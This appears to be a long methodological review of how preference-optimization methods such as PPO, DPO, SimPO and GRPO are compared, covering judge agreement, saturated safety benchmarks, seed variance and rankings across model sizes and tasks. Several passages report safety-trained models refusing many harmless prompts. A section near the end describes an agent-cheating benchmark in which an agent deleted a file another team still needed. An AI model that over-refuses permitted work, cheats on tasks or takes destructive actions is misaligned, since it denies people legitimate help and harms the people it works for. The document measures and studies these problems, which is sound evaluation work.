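Win rate and average reward can even peak at different points in training. A policy that scores 1 point above the baseline on every prompt beats it 73% of the time. A policy that scores 10 points above the baseline on a tenth of the prompts and ties on the rest has the same average reward, but it wins only 55% of the time. If further training changes a policy from the first kind to the second, its win rate will fall while its average reward stays the same. Tang and colleagues, who also measured win rates, warn that their curves are "not an apple-to-apple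 comparison" with the reward curves from 2022.

A fall in the curve can also have different causes in the two experiments. In the gold-model setup, the score falls because the proxy doesn't match the gold model. In the summarization experiment, people labeled the training data and GPT-4 judged the results. If they disagree about what makes a good summary, a policy that learns the labelers' preferences too well will lose comparisons, even if the labelers would still like its summaries.

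The 2022 PPO formula's fit to DPO's win rates is not strong evidence that PPO and DPO behave alike. *RePO* (2025) replaces the square root of KL in the formula with a quantity measured on training batches and also reports an accurate fit to win rates. A curve with two adjustable parameters that can rise and then fall will probably fit a lot of data with that shape.

### When two judges agree

If two different judges rank the same models in the same order, the ranking is less likely to be due to the quirks of either judge. Mahadik and colleagues tested this in their study of DPO settings, using an 80B Qwen3 model and a 31B Gemma 4 model as judges. At each model size, both judges ranked the same nine combinations of learning rate and β on four chat benchmarks and on their average. The table shows the rank correlation between the two judges.

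| Size of the trained model | Average of four benchmarks | Lowest single benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.27 | −0.73 |
| 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 4B | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 14B | 0.95 | 0.45 |

From 1.7 billion parameters up, the judges agreed closely on the average ranking but much less closely on some single benchmarks. Averaging several benchmarks is therefore an easy way to reduce the influence of any one judge.

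At 0.6 billion parameters, the judges' rankings no longer agreed. Their correlation was −0.27, which is consistent with two unrelated rankings when there are only nine settings. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the smallest model's responses may have been too similar in quality to tell apart. If so, each judge's ranking would mostly reflect noise or the judge's own biases. A team that tests algorithms on a very small model to save compute could have the same problem.

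The benchmark can matter as much as the judge. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, three of the four chat benchmarks ranked the nine settings almost identically, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.95. AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with all three, between −0.17 and −0.42. Mahadik and colleagues consider a possible cause to be that only AlpacaEval 2 had the judge give a one-token verdict with no explanation. Its length correction could also lower the rank of settings that produce longer answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 for their main ranking of a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, so this disagreement between benchmarks makes their MT-Bench check more valuable.

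Agreement between judges only partly protects against judge bias. Two models that learned from similar text and similar human preferences can both favor long or agreeable answers, and Mahadik and colleagues say that their test doesn't rule out shared biases. All nine settings used DPO, so the judges could agree on which DPO model is best and still disagree on whether a PPO model, whose answers differ in style and length, is better than all of them.

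A small human study would test this more directly and cost far less than replacing the gold model throughout. If each human label is right 80% of the time, a true win rate of 60% will appear as 56%. About 540 comparisons would give an 80% chance of distinguishing that from a tie. A team could use them to compare the one PPO model and the one DPO model its conclusion depends on, choosing both models before anyone sees the human results.

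## Safety scores that are near their limit

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can't rank two methods if both get perfect scores. This happens often in safety testing, where a typical test sends a model a few hundred harmful requests and counts the refusals. A test is saturated when nearly every model scores so close to the limit that the scores no longer distinguish them.

Suppose a PPO model and a DPO model each refuse all of 400 harmful requests. They may be equally safe, or the test may be too small to reveal that one is less safe. A model with a true failure rate of 0.75% would refuse all 400 requests about 5% of the time, assuming the requests are independent, so a perfect score can't rule out failure rates up to roughly that level. In a product that receives a million such requests, one model might answer 7,500 of them and the other none.

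If one method has no failures in 400 prompts, the other must have at least six for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The next table shows how many prompts each method needs for an 80% chance of detecting that one fails half as often as the other.

| True failure rates | Prompts per method |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 80 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
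| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |

With 400 prompts, finding no significant difference is informative in the first row but almost uninformative in the last. Researchers can check which case applies by testing a model they know is less safe, such as the SFT model before any safety training. If that model also scores 99%, equal scores for PPO and DPO are very weak evidence that the two are equally safe.

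### Flat curves on a reward–KL chart

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability σ(s − d), where s is the strength of its tendency to refuse, d is the difficulty of the request, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The SFT model has s = 4. Method A raises s by 1 for each unit of √KL, and method B raises it by 0.5. The table shows refusal rates on an easy test (d = 0) and a hard one (d = 5).

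| KL, in nats | A, easy test | B, easy test | A, hard test | B, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 73% | 50% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 88% | 62% |

When the chart plots scores on the easy test, both methods appear as the same flat line along the top, and a reader could conclude that neither the method nor the drift affects safety. On the hard test, though, B needs four times as much KL as A to reach 50%. Better KL estimates wouldn't help with the easy test, because its curves are flat. Capability tests have the same problem. The methods that Chaudhry compared all scored between 92% and 97% on easy problems and differed clearly only on hard ones.

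An easy test can also hide damage. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one trained on web text at the end of pretraining and the other on safety-related text. DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena then made both versions refuse harmful requests less often. The drops in refusal rate below are in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

| Test | Refusals lost, web text | Refusals lost, safety text |
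|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| BeaverTails | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 15.5 | 11.7 |

The safety text prevented about a quarter of the loss on two of the tests and more than a third on AdvBench. But on AdvBench that comes to 0.6 points, which few studies could detect. A team that used only AdvBench would probably conclude that DPO does almost no harm to refusals and that the pretraining text makes no difference.

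### The audit of HELM Safety

HELM Safety, a suite from Stanford, combines five safety tests into one score per model. Four of the five could plausibly measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether they do, using HELM's published results for 81 models. Two language models had graded every answer, and the team counted an answer as a pass only when both gave it full marks.

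Even under this strict rule, the average pass rates on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest were between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every prompt. The team considers all three tests saturated for this group of models, though the tests may still distinguish between weaker models. The average on HarmBench, the fourth test, was 67%. Detecting that one model fails half as often as another takes about 630 prompts per model if the model that fails more often has a failure rate of 7%, and about 100 if its rate is 33%, the average on HarmBench.

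HELM's information about refusal therefore comes mostly from HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues ran two tests from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, to check whether a HarmBench score reflects a single trait.

#### One score or several

If a single tendency to refuse explains the results, one number per model should predict which prompts each model passes. The team tested this with item response theory, which estimates a trait for each model and a difficulty for each prompt, much like s and d above, as well as how sharply each prompt separates strong models from weak ones. They fitted several versions to 80% of the results and predicted the remaining 20%.

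The table gives the prediction error as log-loss, along with the equivalent (geometric mean) probability that each version gave to the actual result.

| Version | Log-loss | Probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, with a minimum pass rate for each prompt | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three traits, by type of prompt | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, by subject | 0.255 | 77% |

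The three types are direct requests (199), requests set in a longer context (99), and requests to reproduce copyrighted text (100). The three-trait version beat the best single-trait version in all five random splits of the data. A model's trait for direct requests correlated at 0.79 with its trait for contextual ones, but its copyright trait correlated with those two at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it, and much less on whether it recognizes and declines a harmful request.

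After the team removed the copyright prompts, separate traits for direct and contextual requests still predicted better than one trait, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. However, this check included only the basic single-trait version, not the one with minimum pass rates, which had done much better on the full set. The case for separating direct from contextual requests is therefore weaker than the case for separating copyright.

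#### Equal scores from different developers

The other test compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If HarmBench measured only one trait, models with the same amount of that trait should be equally likely to pass a given prompt, whoever built them. When the team matched models on a single overall score, 13 prompts showed a difference between developers too large to attribute to chance. That number fell to one when they matched models on their score for the prompt's type.

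So some apparent differences between developers may come from combining different behaviors in one score. Stewart and colleagues don't rule out real differences, because the narrower scores come from the same prompts and could absorb those differences. The groups are also small, and models from one developer resemble each other. A similar comparison of closed and open models flagged no prompts, although their average scores were 0.776 and 0.507. The method flags prompts on which equally strong models differ, so a large overall gap isn't enough for it to flag a prompt.

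The same thing could happen when researchers compare algorithms. In this invented example, two models have the same HarmBench score.

| | Direct | Contextual | Copyright | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO model | 80% | 60% | 48% | 67% |
| DPO model | 70% | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The DPO model complies with many more dangerous requests but reproduces fewer song lyrics, and these differences offset each other in the total score. Reporting the three types separately would show this without new data. But each type has only 100 or 200 prompts, so the separate scores are noisier than the total.

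### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. To rule out this explanation for its own results, *DOG-DPO* (2026) also measures refusals on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution. It counts a partial refusal as half a refusal.

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) showed how large the problem can be. They tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and two versions of it with added safety training, SafePATH and STAR-1. The harder requests in the table never state their harmful aim, so the model has to infer it from the context.

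| Model | Safe on direct requests | Safe on harder requests | Refuses harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both safety-trained models score 100% on direct requests, but SafePATH scores 27 points higher than STAR-1 on harder ones. Both are much less useful than the original model on harmless prompts. Of 250, the original would refuse 4, SafePATH 103 and STAR-1 91. The 100% scores are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The test used only 100 requests, too few to rule out a 3% failure rate, and Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if a judge gave it the highest of five harm ratings, so an answer that gave partial help would pass.

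These over-refusal rates come from particular trained models and may not hold for other models trained with SafePATH or STAR-1. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested methods with the same names on what appears to be the same 7-billion-parameter model, and measured over-refusal on XSTest at 0% for SafePath and 2.4% for STAR-1. SafePath also barely reduced harmful answers in their tests, so the safety training probably changed the two teams' models to different degrees. The two teams may also have used different judges.

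Preference optimization can cause the same harm. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with DPO on safety data refused 69.2% of harmless prompts. With CAA, a method that steers a model by adjusting its internal activations, the rate was 50.0%. Both models scored 58.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so a team that checked only MMLU would have missed the difference. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) builds adjustable safety controls out of trained models. The controls built with PPO balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than those built with DPO but tended to be overcautious.

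Refusal rates on harmful requests are hard to compare between two methods that refuse harmless requests at very different rates. One solution is to vary each method's settings and plot its frontier, with refusals of harmful requests on one axis and refusals of harmless ones on the other. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports both rates for SFT and two versions of DPO, which is the minimum a reader needs. A method that refuses more harmful requests at the same over-refusal rate is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If a gain disappears when over-refusal is equal, the method has probably only made the model more cautious.

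### Whether recent comparisons had room to show a difference

Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with seven other ways of training reasoning models to be safe, on four models and several tests. The table gives some of their results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The first three columns are rates of harmful answers, so lower is better. Beacon is their own method, which adds imitation of safe answers to GRPO.

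| Method | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Refuses harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.5% | 35.1% | 38.4% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 27.7% | 30.1% | 2.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 0.3% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| Beacon | 0.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The models had almost no room to improve on StrongREJECT. The percentages fit a test of 313 prompts, on which GRPO gave seven harmful answers and the starting model gave 14. If the two models' failures were unrelated, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. ThinkSafe and Beacon tied with one harmful answer each. ThinkSafe gave between two and four times as many harmful answers as Beacon on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, so they tied on StrongREJECT because it had too little room to separate them.

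A safety test with scores near their limit can still detect a decline in safety, even when it can't rank improvements. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GRPO lowered the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench and WildJailbreak but raised it on StrongREJECT from 8.3% to 32.0%.

The methods also differed in over-refusal. On an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, GRPO cut harmful answers on HarmBench from 52.3% to 18.8%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. Beacon cut harmful answers to a similar 20.9%, with over-refusal still at 0.4%. On the other three models, GRPO's over-refusal stayed between 0.8% and 6.4%.

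#### Saturation during training

Easy or impossible prompts can also weaken GRPO's safety training because, as in Chaudhry's experiment, only groups with mixed results contribute to the update. If each response is safe with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe responses is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

If p is the probability that a response is safe, the chance that a group of eight responses contains both safe and unsafe ones is 99% when p is one half, but only 8% when p is 1% or 99%. In a preliminary run by Chen and colleagues, half the groups were entirely unsafe. DPO on fixed pairs can still learn from differences in safety, provided that each pair contains a safe and an unsafe response. A comparison on very hard prompts could therefore favor DPO because of the choice of prompts, and a reader might wrongly attribute GRPO's poor safety results to the algorithm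 in general.

#### The same test on other models

Whether a test is saturated also depends on the models. Fu and colleagues took their direct requests from AdvBench, and all 15 models in their main comparison scored 100% on them in short contexts. But in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), DPO reached a safety rate of only 45.2% on AdvBench with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 78.3% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. POET, a modified version of DPO, raised these rates to 82.1% and 87.3%. AdvBench scores clearly differed between the two methods, though some of the gain might come from excess caution, which AdvBench doesn't measure.

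Scores can also get stuck at the bottom. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tried to make models safer by telling them to act as a safety monitor. This raised an ordinary chat model's refusal rate on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%, but two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused 0% of the time under every persona tested. The instruction may have had no effect on these two models, but counting refusals couldn't have detected a small one. Hu and colleagues included HarmBench among their tests. Chen and colleagues measured harmful answers on HarmBench and found rates of 57.0% and 52.3% for their two R1-distilled models, which leaves room for the rates to rise or fall.

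### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to use harder prompts. Fu and colleagues' harder requests lowered the average safety score of the 15 models from 100% to between 52% and 60%, depending on the type, and individual scores ranged from 7% to 93%. However, a harder prompt may also test something else, such as whether the model can follow a complicated request. The team checked for this with harmless requests of the same structure. One of the models understood these in 95% to 100% of cases, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain its unsafe answers.

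The way a team finds hard prompts can also decide the result. Suppose a PPO model and a DPO model each fail on 5% of prompts, independently of each other. If the team keeps only the prompts that broke the PPO model, and that model gives the same responses when retested, it will fail on all of them, while the DPO model will fail on about 5%. Choosing prompts with a third model, or attacking each model separately with the same effort, avoids this bias.

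Graded harm scores keep information that a pass mark loses. Stewart and colleagues failed any answer without full marks from both judges, while Fu and colleagues passed any answer short of the worst rating, so the same half-helpful answer could fail in one study and pass in the other. Averaging the grades avoids choosing a cutoff, but frequent mild harm and rare severe harm can then get the same score. On a scale from 1 to 5, 100 answers average 1.04 if one is rated 5 and the rest 1, or if four are rated 2 and the rest 1. Grades also depend more on the judge, whose errors may favor one method.

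Testing both methods on the same prompts takes no extra work, and a paired analysis can then detect a difference with fewer prompts. Only prompts on which exactly one method fails help decide between them. If method A fails on 1% of prompts and method B fails on half of those and no others, a paired test needs about 1,600 prompts for 80% power, compared with 4,700 per method for separate sets. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed if the two methods' failures are unrelated.

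Another option is to sample many responses to each prompt. A model that fails on 0.5% of attempts has a 39% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a model that fails on 1% has a 63% chance. About 64 prompts would then be enough to distinguish the two models, if every prompt had the same failure rate. That is 6,400 responses per method, so repeated sampling reduces the work of writing prompts but not the compute.

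#### Agent tasks

Tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, measure both what a model does and what it refuses to do. *SafeEvolve* (2026) compares three baselines in the same environment: SFT on the model's successful attempts, DPO on ranked attempts, and GRPO. The DPO ranking puts safe and useful attempts above those with successful attacks, harmful compliance, invalid tool calls or unfinished tasks. A model can't rank well by refusing everything, because that leaves tasks unfinished. The training data still differ, since SFT and DPO learn from the starting model's attempts while GRPO generates new ones.

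Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Cheating rates among the 20 models varied widely, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

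The test easily separates models at opposite ends of this range, but not models with similar scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. Each variant of a scenario ran five times, but repeating a scenario adds less information than writing a new one if an agent tends to behave the same way each time. The best models also have cheating rates close to zero, and 25 scenarios are too few to rank GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) against GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%).

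The tracker compares finished products, which differ in their pretraining, data, size and safety training as well as in any preference optimization, so it can't show whether PPO leads to more cheating than DPO. To find out, researchers would have to run such scenarios on models that share a starting point and differ only in the training method. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data, so outside teams would need its help or their own scenarios. They would also need capable enough models, because a small research model might never find the shortcuts, and its cheating rate would then be close to 0% whichever algorithm had trained it.

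## Whether rankings repeat across seeds, model sizes and tasks

Suppose a team compares a PPO model with a DPO model at equal KL. It has tuned both methods thoroughly and trained both on fresh responses, and its test is accurate and far from saturated. The PPO model agrees with mistaken users 60% of the time and the DPO model 55%. That gap could still be specific to those two training runs, to models of that size or to the questions in that test.

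A training run's seed is a number that fixes its random choices, such as the order of the examples. Retraining with a new seed gives a slightly different model, so a team can average out this noise by training with more seeds. But more seeds at one model size and on one task don't show whether the ranking holds at other sizes or on other tasks. If DPO works better for small models and PPO for large ones, even a hundred seeds at one size will give the wrong ranking for the other.

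### One seed per method

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe with different seeds, keeping the data, hyperparameters and test fixed. The scores varied roughly twice as much as the error that papers usually quote, which accounts only for the choice of test questions. If the standard deviation between runs is twice the quoted error, the total error is about 2.2 times the quoted one. Two equally good methods, each trained once, would then appear significantly different 38% of the time instead of 5%.

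How much results vary across seeds also depends on the method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models in five ways with three seeds each. The typical standard deviation of its agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, and DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed. Three seeds therefore give more precise results for some methods than for others.

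Many papers still use only one seed. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) compared three new variants of DPO with nine existing methods, and every model in the main results used seed 42. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best variant won 65.3% of comparisons with DPO on 800 prompts. The 95% interval, 62.0% to 68.6%, accounts only for the choice of prompts, as the paper acknowledges. If seeds added twice as much noise as prompts, the variant's lead over DPO would hold, but its 6-point lead over SimPO, which won 58.9% against DPO, might not.

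Khorasani and colleagues leave wider replication to future work, citing the cost of training, but they did repeat three earlier variants with a second seed. Each variant's win rate against DPO changed by less than a point, but its average reward lead at least doubled, and the interval around that lead no longer included zero. All three variants were compared with the same DPO model at each seed, so one slightly weaker DPO run could have raised all three leads.

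### The OXRL study

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the most direct test of whether rankings repeat. Li built OXRL, a codebase in which 51 algorithms share data handling, training and testing code, and used it for about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 chat models. The main test was GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 grade-school math problems. The preference methods trained the models on pairs of their own answers to the training problems, while SFT trained them on the dataset's solutions.

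Eight algorithms were tested on models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, four on models with 3 billion, and five on models with 7 billion. The table leaves out two versions of GRPO that did badly. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference policy and scores a response by its average log-probability per token.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
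|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | not run | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run | not run |

Among the five methods tested at both 1.5B and 7B, SimPO moved from last at 1.5B to first at 7B, and SFT moved from first to last. Nine of the ten pairs of methods changed order. Li attributes the reversal to model size and advises practitioners to test algorithms at the size they plan to deploy.

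#### Answer format

The table uses strict scoring, which counts an answer only if it follows a required format. Flexible scoring accepts a number without the format. At 3B, the starting model scored 10.7% by the strict rule and 62.9% by the flexible one, so the apparent collapse at that size is mostly a formatting problem. Whether training helped also depends on the scoring rule. In the original 3B run, SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%. DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score further, to 42.9% and 40.6%.

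At 7B, the scoring rule changes the winner:

| Method | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

SimPO falls from first to fourth, less than a point ahead of SFT. Li takes SimPO's higher score under strict than flexible scoring as a sign of good formatting. But by default, the testing software's flexible scoring takes the last number in the response as the answer. A response can then pass strict scoring but fail flexible scoring only if the model gives the right answer in the right format and later writes a different number. If Li used the default settings, the SimPO model did this on at least 4.9% of the problems.

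The reversal between SFT and DPO is more robust. With flexible scoring, SFT led DPO by 5.8 points at 1.5B but trailed it by 4.7 at 7B. Model size may not fully explain the reversal, because the two methods used different training text. A weak model can gain a lot by imitating the dataset's solutions, while a stronger one may already write better ones.

#### The 7B runs

All the 7B models used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The smaller models in the main comparison used full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. To test whether this difference caused the reversal, Li trained SFT, DPO and SimPO both ways at 3B. The strict scores differed between the two methods by 0.3, 1.6 and 0 points respectively, and Li concluded that model size caused the reversal.

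The hardware couldn't fully fine-tune a 7B model, so the most important comparison, LoRA against full fine-tuning at 7B, is missing. LoRA could make a large difference at 7B even if it makes none at 3B. The 3B check also relied on strict scores, which mostly measured formatting at that size. Two of its three LoRA scores match the original full fine-tuning scores to the hundredth of a point, at 18.04% for SFT and 6.90% for SimPO. That could be chance, or the LoRA setting may not have taken effect in those runs.

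Li's code also never passed the seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the data, so repeated SFT and preference runs saw the examples in the same order and nearly always produced the same score. After fixing this, Li retrained all five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. SimPO averaged 38.7%, down from 43.4% in the original run, and DPO averaged 49.1%, down from 51.2%, but the ranking of the five methods did not change. At 3B, the two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

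Li did not rerun the 7B models, so each 7B score effectively comes from one seed, although the paper prints "±0.0" beside three of them. SimPO's strict lead over DPO is 2.0 points, which is only about 1.4 standard errors if we count just the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

#### SimPO's settings

SimPO's loss for a preference pair is

−ln σ(β × gap − γ)

where the gap is the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's. The ratio γ/β is the gap the loss aims for. The main text of Li's paper says that the DPO variants used their published default settings. Its appendix lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, a target gap of 5 nats per token.

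Published SimPO settings vary widely. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the method, searched β values of 2.0 and 2.5 and ended with target gaps between 0.12 and 0.8. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched the same two β values and chose 2.5 for all four of its models. Khorasani and colleagues also used 2.5. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) recommends 1.0 to 1.5, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched values as low as 0.3.

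If the chosen response's tokens have a typical probability of 74%, the rejected response's tokens need a typical probability of 33% to reach a gap of 0.8 and 0.5% to reach a gap of 5. A probability that low would wreck the model's ability to write anything similar. Li's settings also largely stop the loss from giving less weight to pairs that the model already separates well. Each pair's weight in training is proportional to σ(γ − β × gap). With β at 2.5 and γ at 1.4, the weight falls from 0.80 to 0.25 as the gap grows from 0 to 1. With Li's settings, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60. *ξ-DPO* (2026) identifies this filtering of well-separated pairs as a reason why SimPO is so sensitive to β.

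*SimPO* found that raising γ made the chosen responses less likely, and that it helped the model at first but eventually damaged it. In *RePO*, raising β from 1 to 10 with γ fixed steadily improved SimPO's chat results. SimPO's last place at the small sizes is therefore poor evidence against the algorithm, because better settings would probably raise its rank.

It is harder to say how far. *SimPO* reports that, even with tuned settings, training on chat data lowered SimPO's GSM8K score from 28.1% to 22.2% on one Mistral model and from 40.5% to 35.3% on another. Li's bad setting can't explain the reversal alone, since the 7B model had it too. Larger models may tolerate that setting better, or LoRA may have limited the damage. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings for DPO can change with model size, so the ranking of methods can change across sizes at fixed settings but stay the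 same when the methods are tuned.

Khorasani and colleagues provide some independent support for a milder version of Li's size effect. They fully fine-tuned both of their Llama models and set β to 2.5 for SimPO, which avoids the LoRA problem and the low β in Li's comparison. SimPO won 51.2% of comparisons with DPO at 1 billion parameters and 58.9% at 8 billion. This is only suggestive because they ran one seed per size.

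### Twenty variants and nineteen tests

In a separate experiment, Li trained DPO and 19 variants of it at 1.5B parameters, with five seeds each. The table shows some of the GSM8K results. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the variant and DPO were equally good.

| Variant | Mean accuracy | SD between seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
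| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| Hinge | 49.9% | 2.4 | +0.1 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A variant exactly as good as DPO then has a 5% chance of testing as significantly different. With 19 independent tests of such variants, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/19 = 0.0026. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, even though these tests aren't independent, since they all use the same five DPO runs.

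Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO in the corrected test, and it performed worse. Li concludes that changes to DPO's loss make a difference of about one point and that practitioners can safely use the original.

The correction reduces false alarms but makes real differences easier to miss. AlphaPO was 8.1 points behind DPO, and that difference was also not significant after correction, so a non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equal. For ORPO, the corrected confidence interval runs from about 2 points worse than DPO to about 10 points better. A team that had planned only to compare ORPO with DPO would have needed no correction and could have reported the same 4.1-point difference as significant.

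Five seeds are too few for the differences in question. Li's appendix claims an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, or 0.8 standard deviations. But with five seeds per variant, that chance is about 20% without the correction and 2% with it. If every variant is as noisy as DPO was, an 80% chance of detection with the correction requires a true difference of nearly 8 points. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 150 seeds per variant. The 100 small runs took about 30 GPU-hours, so the 3,000 runs needed would take only about 900.

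To show that a variant performs the same as DPO for practical purposes, a team would have to choose a margin in advance, such as one point either way, and find that the confidence interval for the difference fits inside it. Hinge had almost exactly the same average as DPO, but the uncorrected 95% interval for the difference extends from −3.3 to +3.5 points.

The results contain signs that the variants differ. Without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest, the averages of the other 18 have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If those 18 were equally good, noise would produce a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so chance alone can't plausibly explain the spread. The one-point estimate also looks too low. It fits the 1.2-point range among DPO, IPO and KTO at 1.5B before the seed fix, but the range after the fix was 3.2 points.

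According to the appendix, the seed bug caused 12 of the 20 variants to end all five runs with identical losses. Identical models should give nearly identical scores, but every variant's scores vary between seeds. If the bug did affect those runs, the five seeds amount to one and the tests aren't valid. The appendix's description may be out of date, since the averages for DPO and SimPO are close to those from the corrected runs.

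The tuned chat comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues better supports Li's practical advice. No method clearly beat DPO, and SimPO performed about as well as DPO.

### From one task to another

Li also tested five of the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 19.3 points on GSM8K to 0.54 on MATH. SimPO rose from last to second, and GRPO fell from first to fourth. Li reads this as evidence that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training.

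| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.0% | 26.58% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 27.04% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.64% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.50% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.72% |

The MATH scores have a standard error of about 0.6 points each, so their order is probably noise rather than a reversal. The test is not saturated, because the scores are not near a limit. All five models were trained on GSM8K, and Li reports no MATH score for the starting model, so the methods may not have changed performance on MATH. Li did include the starting model on three general tests of reasoning and common sense, and every trained model's average was within 0.3 points of the starting model's. Training models with each method on MATH problems would show whether the ranking from GSM8K carries over.

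Rankings can also change when the test and the model size stay the same. *SimPO* compared nine methods on GSM8K after preference training on chat data. When training started from a 7B Mistral base model that the team had fine-tuned, ORPO came first with 42.2% and DPO seventh with 21.8%. When training started from Mistral's own chat model, DPO came first with 40.3% and ORPO eighth with 36.9%. The second set of scores spans only 5 points, so its exact order means little, but ORPO no longer had its 20-point lead over DPO.

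Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern on AlpacaEval 2 with tuned settings. SimPO beat DPO by 2.6 and 9.9 points when training started from base models, but lost by 2.5 and 0.5 points when it started from chat models. The chat models were trained on pairs of their own responses, which differed less in length than the public pairs used for the base models. They suspect SimPO did worse on the chat models because its length correction had less to correct.

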